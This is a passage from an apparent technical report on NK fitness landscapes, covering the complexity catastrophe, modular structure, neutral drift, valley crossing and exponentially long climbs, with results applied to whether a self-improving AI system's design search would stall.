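The full results for N = 96 show that the relation between K and peak height is not a steady decline.

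| K | Random partners | Neighbours in a row | Separate blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | – |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.70 | – |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 48 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 95 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

(The block figures follow from Kauffman and Weinberger's results for smaller landscapes. Twelve separate blocks of eight parts are twelve fully interdependent landscapes with N = 8, each of which averages 0.66. K in this column is 7, 15, 23 and 47 where the row has 8, 16, 24 and 48.)

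With random partners, walks end highest when each part depends on about four others. They fall back to the level of the smooth landscape only when each part depends on 24 others, a quarter of the system. Solow, Burnetas and colleagues, in *On the Expected Performance of Systems with Complex Interactions Among Components*, explain the rise and fall as a trade-off. When parts don't depend on each other (K = 0), each part chooses between two random contributions, and the better of the two averages 2/3. At K = 2, each part's table has eight entries, the highest of which averages 8/9. The parts cannot all have their highest entry, because a state that suits one part may lower the contribution of another. When K is small, these conflicts are few and the wider choice outweighs them, but the conflicts dominate when K is large.

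Durrett and Limic proved that the complexity catastrophe does not occur at fixed K, at least when the parts are arranged in a row and interact with their neighbours. As N grows, a peak's height per part settles to a constant, and so does the best design's. They also showed that most peaks on a large landscape have nearly the same height, so it matters little which one a climber reaches.

For K = 1, the constants are known exactly for some kinds of random contribution. With the negative contributions described above, peaks average −0.481 per part, compared with −0.5 when the parts are independent, so even one partner per part raises the average peak slightly. For positive contributions that average 1, Durrett and Limic cite a result by Evans and Steinsaltz that peaks average 1.617 and the best design reaches 1.785. An average peak has nearly 80% of the best design's advantage over the average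 design. Premise S3 of the stalling argument is false on landscapes like these, because the walk is long and ends at a good peak.

As K grows, Durrett and Limic expect the advantage of peaks over the average design to shrink like √(log(K + 1)/(K + 1)). They reason that a group of K + 1 parts behaves roughly like a small, fully interdependent landscape, so the averaging formula applies with K + 1 in place of N. If they are right, the height of the peaks on a large landscape depends on the size of K and not on its ratio to N. A system with a million parts in blocks of 1,000 would have peaks at about 0.53, even though each part depends on only a thousandth of the others. The catastrophe would then not require K to grow in proportion to N. Any unlimited growth in K would eventually be enough, but if K grew slowly, the peaks would fall close to the average only in very large systems.

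### Which parts depend on which

The table also shows that for the same K, random partners give the highest peaks and separate blocks the lowest. Nowak and Krug found the same order at every K between the extremes. Blocks give lower peaks at equal K because they concentrate the conflicts. A climber stuck within a block cannot escape through a change elsewhere, because nothing elsewhere affects the block. The low peaks are surprising because engineers usually regard modules as the cure for excessive interdependence.

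Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, found a similar pattern in the number of peaks. Landscapes whose parts interact in blocks or with neighbours in a row belong to one class. Landscapes with random partners belong to another, which has far fewer peaks. For large K, the number of peaks differs between the classes by a factor of about (K + 1)^(N/(K+1)). With 96 parts and K = 15, that would be about 17 million.

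Hwang and colleagues also studied a *star*, in which K of the parts are hubs. Every ordinary part depends on the hubs but not on the other ordinary parts. Once the hubs are set, each ordinary part has a better state whatever states the other ordinary parts are in, so each setting of the hubs allows at most one peak. The landscape has at most 2^K peaks, however many parts there are.

The star is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the catastrophe. Each ordinary part can be set to the better of its two contributions, which averages 2/3. Suppose half the parts are hubs, so K grows in proportion to N. At a peak, the ordinary half still averages 2/3 and the hubs' contributions average about 1/2, so the whole design scores about 0.58 or more at any size. The peaks fall to 0.5 only if influence is spread so widely that changing almost any part disturbs many others.

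A star has a different drawback. After the ordinary parts have adapted to the hubs, changing a hub replaces every contribution with a new random one, and fitness drops back to about 0.5. Hwang and colleagues showed that if K stays fixed, the probability that any such change improves fitness falls towards zero as parts are added. The hubs therefore stay in whatever state they had early on. This has little effect on the fitness finally reached in this model, because different hub settings lead to peaks of similar height in a large system. The effect would be larger if some hub settings were much better than others, which the random tables make unlikely.

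### Relaxing the other assumptions

In *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999) argue that the catastrophe follows inevitably from the model's mathematical assumptions, not from evolution. They report that relaxing any one of these assumptions weakens the catastrophe.

The 1999 paper proposes, for example, a search that can change several parts at once. With up to two changes at a time, a peak on a fully random landscape with 96 parts is the best of 4,657 designs instead of 97, and its score under the formula is 0.62 instead of 0.59. This weakens the catastrophe but does not remove it, because the scores still narrow faster than the growing number of neighbours can offset. The same is true of any fixed number of simultaneous changes.

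Another relaxation gives the parts unequal weights. The standard deviation of fitness depends on how many parts matter, so if a few parts carry most of the weight, adding a thousand minor ones does not narrow the scores or pull the peaks down to the average. In the extreme case where ten of the 96 parts carry all the weight, typical peaks on a fully random landscape are at about 0.73.

The follow-up paper by Solow and colleagues replaces the average with other ways of combining the contributions. The geometric mean leads to almost the same catastrophe, as fitness in large systems falls from about 0.61 without interactions to 0.37 with full interdependence. The catastrophe disappears if a system is as good as its best part, because interactions give the climber more chances to find one excellent contribution. If a system is only as good as its worst part, fitness tends to zero as N grows,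 with or without interactions. The best design with 96 independent parts would score only about 0.09. The effect of growth on a system therefore depends heavily on whether its users value its average performance, its best result or the absence of any failure.

The standard model also makes the entries in each part's table unrelated, so a small change in a part's surroundings can turn an excellent contribution into a terrible one. In *Accessibility of Modified NK Fitness Landscapes*, Nunns and Riehl (2025) propose one version with correlated entries and another in which some parts can switch others off, as regulatory genes do. Correlated entries seem more realistic for engineered systems, where similar configurations usually perform similarly.

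Chanda and Yayavaram (2021), in *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe*, leave the landscape unchanged and alter the search method. They divide a design with 20 parts into four or six sub-units. Each step of the search changes one random part and keeps the change if it raises the total contribution of that part's sub-unit, even if the whole design gets worse. The search also keeps a record of the best design found so far. Across 10,000 landscapes, ordinary hill climbing did about 8% worse at K = 19 than at K = 3, while the new method did about 1% worse.

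This result probably depends on the small size of the system. The climber tried at most a thousand designs, and at K = 19 the landscape is fully random, so on average it can't do better than the best of a thousand random draws. With 20 parts, that is about 0.70, well above the roughly 0.64 where an ordinary walk stops. Scores vary less between designs with 96 parts, so although the new climber still avoids stopping early, it can average at most about 0.60, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary walk.

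### A landscape that moves

All of these models assume that the landscape stays fixed during the search. In *Continuous Evolution in the NK Treadmill Model*, Mehra and Hintze extend the NK model so that the landscape changes at a speed the experimenter sets independently of its ruggedness. They find that adaptation stops if the landscape changes too fast, much as it does if K is too high.

Suppose, for example, that a tenth of all contributions are replaced with new random values every month, and that the average fitness is 0.50. A design with a fitness of 0.70 loses a tenth of its lead over the average, or 0.02, each month, while a design at 0.60 loses only 0.01. The climber stops making progress at the height where its monthly losses equal its gains. Plenty of improvements may still be available there, because local peaks don't cause this limit. A climber that finds improvements faster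 settles at a greater height, so greater search ability helps here in a way that it doesn't help a climber stuck on a fixed peak.

Change can also be useful, because a peak may stop being a peak when the landscape changes. In December 2025, the University of Vermont reported that its computer scientist Lapo Frati and colleagues had simulated digital organisms over thousands of generations. Changing environments helped some populations reach higher peaks and hindered others. An AI system's landscape changes whenever its users bring new tasks or its competitors improve, and these changes could likewise help or hinder it.

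### When K would grow in an AI system

K grows in proportion to N only if each part added to a system affects how well a constant share of the existing parts work. If each part depends on a fifth of the others, a system with 100 parts has about 2,000 dependencies, one with 1,000 parts has about 200,000, and one with 10,000 has about 20 million. Developers would soon be unable to understand a system that grew this way, regardless of how the growth affected the local peaks.

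Programmers avoid this by giving components narrow interfaces. A function that sorts a list works the same way in a small program as in a large one, and the code that calls it depends only on the sorted result. If the design is the scaffold around a language model, many of its parts are functions like this, and K may stay roughly constant as the scaffold grows. But some parts, such as the main prompt or the format in which components exchange data, affect nearly everything. Each resembles the hub of a star network, which does not cause a catastrophe but becomes hard to change.

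More generally, shared resources could make K grow. If one prompt has to describe all the tools in a scaffold, each new description may make the model slightly worse at choosing among the other tools. A fixed budget of memory or computing time has a similar effect, because each component's best setting depends on how much the rest use.

The weights inside a neural network are a more plausible case of dense interdependence, because the effect of one weight can depend on many others. But we can infer little about the peaks from the number of interacting weights alone, because the NK result also assumes that the interactions are effectively random and that the search changes one part at a time, whereas training usually adjusts many weights together in a direction calculated to reduce errors.

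Modular design keeps K from growing by fixing the size of each module. In a fully interdependent system with 960 parts, local peaks have a fitness of about 0.53. If the same parts form 120 blocks of eight, walks end at a fitness of 0.66, the same as with 96 parts in blocks of eight or with a single block. Blocks are the worst arrangement for a given K, but they still do far better than a system in which K grows without limit.

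Small modules also make it possible to test every design instead of hill climbing. A block of eight parts has only 256 versions. If each block can be scored separately, a developer could test every version of every block in a 96-part system in 3,072 trials and be certain to find the best design, which has an average fitness of about 0.78. The best design of a fully interdependent 96-part system is only slightly better, at 0.81, but finding it for certain would take 2^96 trials.

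This works only if the modules are independent and each has its own reliable score. If the only measure is the whole system's performance on a noisy benchmark, a small gain in one module may be impossible to detect. Modularity can itself evolve, but a search confined to changes within fixed modules can't reach designs that divide the system differently.

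## Neutral networks and other routes off a local peak

The walks described so far stop when no single change raises fitness. Many changes leave fitness the same, and a searcher that also accepts these can keep moving. A *neutral network* is a set of designs with equal or nearly equal fitness in which a searcher can get from any design to any other through a series of single changes without leaving the set. Molecular biologists study these networks because many different protein and RNA sequences fold into the same shape and do the same job. Programs have them too. For example, replacing one sorting routine with another that gives the same output changes a program's design but not its score on a test of correct answers.

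### How drift finds a way up

The three-part landscape from the section on the NK model shows how drift works. Suppose each contribution now counts as 1 if it is 0.5 or more, and as 0 otherwise.

| Design | Original fitness | Rounded fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0.47 | 2/3 |
| 001 | 0.50 | 2/3 |
| 010 | 0.43 | 1/3 |
| 011 | 0.53 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| 110 | 0.63 | 1 |
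| 111 | 0.70 | 1 |

On the rounded landscape, a strict climber, which accepts only improvements, gets stuck at 001 because 000 and 011 are only as good and 101 is worse. A drifting climber, which also accepts changes that leave fitness the same, can move to 000. Switching on part 1 there leads to 100, which has fitness 1, although the same change at 001 would have lowered fitness. Moving to 011 instead would have given the climber a different way up, to 111. A drifting climber that tries changes at random takes six trials on average to get from 001 to the top. Over all eight starting designs, the strict climber gets stuck below the top a sixth of the time and the drifting climber never does.

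Drift helps here because of epistasis. The neutral change to part 3 reversed the effect of changing part 1. If the parts were independent, every change would have the same effect anywhere on the plateau, and drifting would reveal no new improvements. On an NK landscape with random partners, one neutral step can alter the effects of at most about K(K + 1) other changes, or six at K = 2 and 20 at K = 4. The interdependence that creates local peaks can therefore also create new improvements for a drifting searcher to find.

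Designs 100 and 111 were separate peaks on the original landscape, and 110 was part of the valley between them. Rounding removes the valley only by giving 0.63 and 0.83 the same score, so all three designs now have equal fitness. The searcher can move freely among them, but it no longer has a reason to prefer the best.

With neutrality, a search does not necessarily stall at a design that has no fitter neighbour. Verel, Ochoa and Tomassini, in *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality*, count a whole neutral network as a local optimum if none of its members has a fitter neighbour. By this definition, the plateau of 000, 001 and 011 is not a local optimum, even though 001 itself has no fitter neighbour.

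### Two NK models with neutrality

Ordinary NK landscapes have practically no neutral changes, because two random decimals are almost never equal. Lionel Barnett's *NKp* model adds neutrality by setting each entry in the parts' tables to zero with probability p. One change replaces K + 1 contributions on average, and it is neutral if all of them are zero before and after. For a random design, the probability of this is p^(2(K+1)), which is about 90% if p = 0.99 and K = 4.

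Newman and Engelhardt introduced the *NKq* model in *Effects of neutral selection on the evolution of molecular species*. In this model, each contribution to fitness can take only q equally spaced values from 0 to 1. Neutrality is greatest at q = 2, where every contribution is 0 or 1. If K = 4, a single change replaces five of these contributions with new ones, and their total stays the same about a quarter of the time.

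Newman and Engelhardt ran climbers that accept equal fitness on landscapes with N = 20 and K = 4. The climbers ended higher when the contributions could take fewer values. Their explanation is that the largest neutral networks *percolate*, meaning they spread through the whole space, so every design is close to them. A climber drifts across one such network until it finds a way up to a fitter one. Eventually it reaches a network too small to percolate, which confines it to one region, where it can climb no higher than the best peak. In the simulations, the climbers' final fitness closely followed that of the fittest percolating network.

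These heights are weaker evidence than they look. Contributions of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.289 for random decimals, so fitness values are spread 1.73 times as widely at q = 2. A climber that reaches 0.71 on an ordinary landscape would reach about 0.86 on a copy stretched by that factor around the mean of 0.5, without any help from neutrality. Geard, Wiles and colleagues warn in *A Comparison of Neutral Landscapes* that this difference makes heights incomparable between the models.

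The models can be compared by the level of interdependence, K, at which climbers do best. Geard and colleagues ran 200 climbers for 1,500 generations on landscapes with 100 parts. Climbers ended with the highest fitness at K = 4 on ordinary and NKq landscapes, but at K = 8 on NKp landscapes with p = 0.99. The size of the tables probably explains the difference. On these NKp landscapes, a part's table has 32 entries at K = 4, and most such tables contain only zeros, so most parts can never contribute to fitness. At K = 8, the table has 512 entries, about five of which are not zero.

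Neutral changes are most common around average fitness on NKq landscapes and at the lowest fitness on NKp landscapes. In both, they become scarcer as the climber rises, so drift is easiest early in the climb, when the climber needs it least. For example, on a fully random NKq landscape with N = 20 and q = 2, a design of average fitness (10 of its 20 contributions equal to 1) has 3.5 equally fit neighbours on average, while a design with 15 contributions equal to 1 has only 0.3.

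Verel and colleagues examined every design on landscapes with 18 parts. For any K, more neutrality meant fewer local optima when each optimal network was counted as one optimum. This result doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, though having fewer optima does not by itself make them higher.

Drift can't prevent the complexity catastrophe either. On a fully random landscape, a drifting climber does no better on average than random sampling. With 1,000 parts that each contribute 0 or 1, the best of a million random designs scores only about 0.58.

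### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

A population on a landscape with neutral networks improves in bursts. Newman and Engelhardt simulated 1,000 sequences that reproduced in proportion to their fitness. Average fitness stayed almost flat for long periods, called *epochs*, while the sequences kept changing. It then jumped when one member reached a fitter network and its descendants took over. Epochs tended to lengthen as fitness rose, because the higher networks are smaller and harder to find. Improvement therefore slows in the sense used in this report, even though each jump is abrupt.

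An epoch and a stall look the same from outside, because scores alone do not show whether a searcher is drifting towards an exit or has nowhere to go. For a single design with 96 parts on a strict peak, testing all 96 single-part changes is enough to prove that none of them helps. On a plateau, each neutral step brings new neighbours, so repeated failures make an exit less likely but cannot rule one out. If one trial in 1,000 finds an improvement, a run of 1,000 failures still has a probability of 37%. It takes about 3,000 failures to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and even they do not rule out a rate of one in 10,000. If each trial means running an AI agent on a benchmark for an hour, 3,000 trials in sequence take about four months.

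More searchers shorten the wait, but not in proportion. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) simulated populations on a completely flat landscape with a single exit. The waiting time fell roughly as the population size to the power of 3/4, so doubling the population cut the wait by about 40% instead of half. Members of a population share recent ancestors, so they cluster together, and some test designs that others have already tested. Doubling the mutation rate cut the wait by about 60%, because it also spread the population out. A thousand copies of one AI agent that start from the same code would waste effort in the same way unless something made them explore different regions.

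### Crossing a valley

If no plateau leads off a peak, a searcher can still leave it by passing through worse designs. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield calculated how long this takes for a population of M members in which each part of a design mutates with probability μ per generation. All members start on a peak, and a better design is *w* changes away, with only worse designs in between. The peak is σ times as fit as those worse designs.

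In each generation, about *w*μM members take a first step in a useful direction. Their descendants survive for roughly 1/log σ generations, because they have to compete with the fitter members still on the peak. During that time, each further change they need has a probability of about μ/log σ, and they need *w* − 1 of them. The changes can occur in any order, which gives *w*! different paths. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's simplified formula for the waiting time, in generations, is

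(1 / (*w*! M μ)) × (log σ / μ)^(*w*−1)

The following waits assume a population of 1,000 and a mutation rate of one in 10,000.

| Changes needed | Valley 10% below the peak | Valley 20% below the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5,300 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 million | 8.3 million |
| 4 | 490 million | 4.6 billion |

Doubling the depth of the narrowest valley roughly doubles the wait, while widening a valley by one change multiplies the wait by several hundred. For a particle crossing an energy barrier, by contrast, the height of the barrier matters most. A population differs from a particle because it doesn't have to enter the valley as a whole. A single mutation can take one member to the bottom, however deep it is, while the others stay on the peak, but that member is unlikely to survive there long enough to acquire the remaining changes. A population can cross even a lethal valley two changes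 wide if both changes occur at once in the same member, which would take about 100,000 generations here.

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield then compared valleys with plateaus on a landscape shaped like a staircase. Each design had ten blocks of five parts, and completing the next block raised fitness by one step. Without valleys, the parts of the unfinished blocks could drift freely. Adding a valley two changes wide before each step made the epochs 50 to 250 times as long. To make the plateaus about as slow to cross as the valleys, they had to enlarge the blocks from five parts to twelve, which gave about 128 times as many neutral combinations to explore.

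They concluded that a population will most likely leave by a neutral route if it has one, and otherwise through the narrowest valley. This depends on the plateau being broad and having an exit. In *Predicting Evolution and Visualizing High–dimensional Fitness Landscapes*, Østman and Adami tested a case with only one path of each kind. A population of 100 could reach its target by crossing a valley, a single design with a fitness of 0.7, or by following a longer ridge of neutral changes. Unless mutations were very rare, it usually crossed the valley. A long ridge with no side exits has little of the advantage of a broad network.

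In an engineered search, unlike in a population, developers can keep a worse design for as long as they like, so their variants need not die out in the valley. The remaining difficulty is the number of combinations to try. With 96 parts, there are 4,560 ways to change two of them, 142,880 ways to change three and about 3.3 million ways to change four. Width still makes a valley hard to cross, but each extra change now multiplies the work by about 23 to 31 instead of several hundred.

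Valleys also become more common higher up. Greene and Crona (2014), in *The Changing Geometry of a Fitness Landscape Along an Adaptive Walk*, simulated climbers on NK landscapes and on smooth slopes with random noise added. On both, the share of sign epistasis grew as the climbers rose. Greene and Crona attribute this to regression to the mean. Suppose a climber improves a design by making change A and then change B. On a fully random landscape, if the starting design is already in the top 1%, the design with B alone has at least a 99% chance of being worse than the start. B would then have hurt before A, even though it helped after A. A developer who finds early that improvements can be made in almost any order should therefore not expect this to last.

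A valley can also disappear if the test changes. Wang and Dai (2019), in *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes*, alternated between two related NK landscapes with 12 parts, on which some of the contributions had opposite signs. A climber stuck on a peak of one landscape was often on a slope of the other, and by the time the first landscape returned, the climber could be in the basin of a different peak. Climbers on a peak shared by both landscapes stayed there, so alternation drew climbers towards shared peaks, provided the landscapes were similar enough to have good peaks in common but not so similar that switching had no effect. An AI developer could similarly alternate between two benchmarks that test related abilities.

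### Larger moves

In the bicycle example, the conversion kit made it possible to leave the peak by changing three parts in one move. In biology, an *inversion* can also change many letters of DNA at once, by cutting out a stretch, turning it around and putting it back. *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* (Trujillo, Banse and Beslon, 2022) compares climbers that use only inversions with climbers that change one part at a time, on NK landscapes with 100 parts.

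On the fully random landscape, climbers with inversions ended at 0.610 and those without at 0.579. As with climbers that can change two parts at once, the number of neighbours accounts for nearly all of this difference. A 100-part ring allows 10,000 inversions, but about half duplicate others, leaving about 5,000 distinct neighbours instead of 100. The best of 5,000 random scores is about 0.61. Any other set of 5,000 neighbours would do as well on this landscape, and testing them all takes 50 times as many trials as testing 100.

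At lower K, the result depends on whether the move fits the structure of the design. When each part interacted with the parts next to it, inversions raised the best average fitness from 0.707 to 0.747. When each part interacted with random others, inversions raised it only from 0.722 to 0.732 and made no noticeable difference at most values of K up to about 40. Trujillo and colleagues explain that an inversion changes adjacent parts. If those parts also depend on each other, the inversion can rearrange one group without affecting the rest of the design. If the interactions are random, it disturbs fitness contributions throughout the design.

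They also found that inversions make the landscape rougher. Fitness differs more between neighbours under inversions than under single changes at nearly every K, and a landscape with K = 1 is about as rough for inversions as one with K = 50 is for single changes. A larger move set makes the outcome of each move less certain but offers many more moves to choose from. A developer who knows which functions of a program depend on each other can rewrite those together, which is more favourable than rewriting the same amount of code at random.

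### More dimensions

A design can also escape a local peak by acquiring new parts, which add dimensions to the search space. A walker confined to a path may be at the path's highest point, yet could easily climb higher by stepping sideways. Likewise, a peak in the original space may become a saddle in the larger one, still falling away in the old directions but rising in a new one. Michael Conrad called this an *extradimensional bypass*.

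On a fully random landscape, any one new part is unlikely to open a way up from a local peak. If a peak with N parts gets *m* further parts, each adds one neighbour, and the old peak is still higher than all its neighbours with probability (N + 1)/(N + *m* + 1). One new part opens a way up from a 96-part peak about once in 98 cases, and it takes 97 new parts to make the odds even. On smoother landscapes the odds are much better, and a part that interacts with no others has an even chance of improving the design by itself. But such a part leaves the old valley unchanged, so the search gains some height and is still trapped with respect to the other parts.

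Sergey Gavrilets took the argument further and proposed that in spaces with very many dimensions, neutral ridges connect the fit designs, so that isolated peaks disappear. If a share *p* of designs is fit and these are scattered at random, a fit design with N neighbours has *p*N fit neighbours on average. Once that number is above 1, most fit designs tend to belong to a single huge network, much as an epidemic can spread once each case infects more than one other person on average. With 1,000 parts, designs in the top 1% have an average of ten neighbours in the top 1%, and a searcher could cross the space without dropping below that rank.

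The ridge's usefulness depends on what counts as fit. On a fully random landscape with 1,000 parts, a design enters the top 1% with a score of 0.52, so the ridge connects designs that are all barely better than average. If fitness means viability, so that a design either works or doesn't, the ridge is more useful because a searcher can use it to explore very different designs that all work.

Østman and Adami object that the number of peaks on NK landscapes keeps growing exponentially as parts are added. They counted peaks at K = 8 for up to 30 parts and saw no sign of them merging into ridges. This is weak evidence against Gavrilets, because ordinary NK landscapes have almost no exactly neutral changes and so could not have contained neutral ridges at any size. Peaks can also become more numerous while any given peak becomes easier to leave, because the number of designs grows even faster.

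More usefully, they found that on landscapes with 20 parts and small K, high peaks tend to be close together, often only two changes apart. A climber on a good peak would then have to cross only narrow valleys to reach a better one. This clustering can't hold generally, since Chen and Tang proved that when K is a fixed share of N, the nearly best designs on a large landscape typically differ in about half their parts.

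### Measured landscapes

Biologists can now measure the fitness of thousands of variants of a gene, so they can compare the theory with real landscapes. Papkou and colleagues (2023) edited nine DNA letters of *folA*, a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to grow. For more than 260,000 of the 262,144 possible combinations, they measured growth in the presence of an antibiotic that attacks the gene's product. The landscape had 514 peaks, whereas a fully random landscape of the same size, with 27 neighbours per variant, would have about 9,400. Many uphill paths led to the highest peaks. Papkou and colleagues concluded that ruggedness need not obstruct evolution, though it does make it hard to predict which peak a population will reach.

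A second bacterial landscape is less encouraging. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* covers 17,765 variants of the DNA site where the protein TetR attaches to switch off a gene. Fitness was measured by how strongly TetR switched off the gene at each variant. There were 2,092 peaks, or 12% of all variants, and only 58 of them were better than the natural site. About 20% of simulated populations reached one of those 58, compared with the fewer than 3% expected if populations ended on peaks at random, because the high peaks attract populations from larger regions. The other 80% ended on a peak no better than the natural site.

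The count of 2,092 peaks may be too high. The number of possible DNA sequences of a given length is always a power of four, such as 16,384 or 65,536, so some variants must be missing here. A variant looks like a peak if its only better neighbour is missing or if its measured score is too high by chance. Both problems make a landscape seem more rugged than it is.

Peaks cluster on NK landscapes, but they did not cluster in data on three other regulatory proteins of *E. coli*. According to *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, the distance between peaks differed from that between randomly chosen variants by less than 0.1 changes on average. Scattered peaks may be easier to reach from many starting points, according to the study. However, scattering also makes it harder for a searcher stuck on one peak to reach another.

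The number of peaks also depends on what selection favors. Suppose three switches each add one unit of heat, and the best temperature needs two units. Heat rises smoothly with the number of switches turned on, but all three designs with two switches on are separate peaks, since changing any one switch gives too much heat or too little. The peaks are equally high, so it does not matter which one a climber finds. Srivastava and Payne (2022), in *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes*, found a similar pattern in models and in many of 1,137 measured landscapes of how strongly proteins bind to DNA. Selection for a low or intermediate strength usually added peaks, and most were nearly as high as the highest. Premise S3 would be wrong on such a landscape, despite its ruggedness, because the peaks are not mediocre.

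The clearest evidence for neutral networks comes from computer models of RNA, a molecule that folds according to which of its letters pair with each other. Many sequences fold into the same shape, forming large neutral networks. Greenbury and colleagues (2022) assigned a random fitness to each shape in models of RNA and of proteins, and found that climbers could reach the fittest shape from almost any other without crossing a valley. The landscape was less rugged than random assignment would normally make it, because a network of sequences with the same shape borders on a great many other shapes. A thesis on RNA, *The evolutionary dynamics of neutral networks*, likewise found that drift can make helpful mutations more accessible.

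The result depends on how sequence maps to shape. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares ten sets of rules for which letters can pair. For each set, 1,000 simulated populations climbed each of 200 landscapes with random fitness values. On average, more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness under three sets of rules, including the natural one, and more than 70% did so under three others. The remaining four sets did worse. RNA's own rules are thus among the better ones, and we can't assume that an engineered system's mapping will work as well.

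These studies also define a route differently. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* calls a path accessible if fitness never falls along it, which allows neutral steps. The same landscape would look harder to climb under the stricter definition, which requires a gain at every step. The landscapes also cover only a tiny part of an organism, such as nine DNA letters or a short binding site, and no one has measured a complete landscape for a system with hundreds of parts.

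### What neutrality requires

Neutral networks help only if they border better designs. A searcher can keep changing code that never runs without affecting the rest of the program, but these neutral changes don't alter the effects of later changes, so they bring the search no closer to a better design. Smith, Philippides and colleagues (2002), in *Neutrality and ruggedness in robot landscapes*, compared four types of controller for evolved robots and found that neither more neutrality nor less ruggedness alone sped up evolution.

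The searcher also has to tolerate changes that bring no gain, and which changes appear to bring none depends on the precision of the test. An AI agent that solves 70% of tasks will have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points on a benchmark of 100 tasks. A change that lowers its true success rate by one point is then almost impossible to detect. If the developer accepts every change that is not noticeably worse, the agent can lose a point at a time and end up ten points lower without any one test showing a noticeable drop. Comparing the current version with a saved earlier one on a larger test would reveal the loss. Requiring a clear gain from every change would also prevent it, but would rule out neutral drift altogether.

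Natural populations face a related limit, known as the *error threshold*. If the mutation rate is too high, a design with many parts that all have to be right produces mostly damaged copies. Selection then can't keep the population on its peak or plateau, and the population drifts into worse designs. The threshold is near log σ = Lμ, where σ is the peak's fitness relative to its surroundings, L is the number of parts, and μ is the mutation rate per part. With 100 parts and a peak that is 10% fitter than its surroundings, more than about one mutation per 1,000 parts is too many. Newman and Engelhardt expect this limit to be especially severe on neutral landscapes, where the fitter networks are much smaller. An AI developer who keeps an exact copy of the best version can't lose it in this way, so can try changes at a much higher rate.

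### What is left of S2 and S3

Under premise S2, the system makes only small changes and keeps a change only if it helps at once. A developer can very easily relax the second condition by also accepting changes that leave performance the same. Keeping some worse versions as well is only slightly harder, and a later section describes AI agents that do so. Allowing larger changes takes more trials, but a system with information about which of its parts depend on each other can choose those changes well. S2 therefore describes one simple search method, and there is no reason a self-improving system would have to use it.

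According to S3, such walks end early on mediocre peaks. For a strict climber, this is true on some landscapes, such as that of TetR, where about four fifths of simulated populations end no better than the natural site. It is false on others, including landscapes with small K and those where nearly all peaks are high. A searcher that drifts, crosses narrow valleys and makes some larger moves seldom gets stuck permanently on a local peak, so the argument that search stalls has to rest on how long these routes take. For example, a searcher may never find the way up from a plateau if only one in a billion designs leads off it.

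## Landscapes too hard for any searcher to climb quickly

The stalling argument depends on a climber soon reaching a local peak and being unable to leave it. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev has raised the opposite worry, that on some landscapes no searcher can reach even a local peak in a feasible time. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, distinguish two ways an uphill search can fail. It may stop at a peak that is not the highest, or it may keep finding improvements for an astronomical number of steps without reaching any peak, even if the landscape has only one.

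Whether a climb is feasible depends on how its length grows with the number of parts, N. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Strimbu, 2019), a student report from Oxford, calls a landscape *easy* if a climber can reach a local peak in *polynomial* time, and *hard* otherwise. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of N, such as N² or N³. In the worst hard cases the time is *exponential*, meaning each added part multiplies it by a constant factor. With 100 parts, N³ is a million, while 2^N is about 10^30.

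### A long climb to a nearby peak

An uphill walk never visits the same design twice, so with three parts it can have at most seven steps. The following landscape allows a seven-step walk.

| Design | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0 | 001, 010, 100 |
| 001 | 1 | 011, 101 |
| 011 | 2 | 010, 111 |
| 010 | 3 | 110 |
| 110 | 4 | 111, 100 |
| 111 | 5 | 101 |
| 101 | 6 | 100 |
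| 100 | 7 | none |

The only peak is 100, which is one change away from 000. A greedy climber at 000 gets there in one step, and a random climber takes about three on average. A reluctant climber, which always takes the smallest gain, visits every row of the table from top to bottom.

The mathematicians Klee and Minty found a construction of this kind for any number of parts, as Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez explain in *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024). With N parts, the longest walk has 2^N − 1 steps. With 60 parts, a reluctant climber making a million improvements a second would need more than 36,000 years to reach a peak next to its starting point.

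None of these landscapes contains reciprocal sign epistasis, the pattern in which two changes each hurt alone but help together. Kaznatcheev calls landscapes without it *semismooth*. Each has a single peak, and every design has an uphill path to it that changes each wrong part exactly once. A climber on such a landscape can't get trapped, but it may fail to find this short path.

Some landscapes are hard for greedy climbers in particular. Strimbu describes a construction by Kaznatcheev that adds two parts, A and B, to a semismooth landscape. While both are off, the landscape is unchanged, and a greedy climber goes to its peak. There, its best move is to switch on A, and then B. With both on, the landscape is a mirror image of the original at a greater height. The climber is now at the equivalent of its starting point and has to repeat the whole climb, undoing its earlier changes.

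Adding two parts therefore more than doubles the length of the walk, which takes 2,046 steps with 20 parts and about 2 × 10^15 with 100. The final peak differs from the starting design only in A and B, so a climber could reach it in two steps by switching on A, for a small gain, and then B. The greedy climber never does this because another first step always gains more.

Strimbu simulated a population of 200 on the 20-part version. In a typical run, the population first moved away from the peak, with its members' average difference from the peak design rising from two parts to eight. It reached the peak after about 2,900 rounds, compared with about 750 for populations on a smooth landscape with 20 parts. But average fitness on the hard landscape was close to 90% of the maximum after 1,000 rounds, so most of the delay was in gaining the last tenth.

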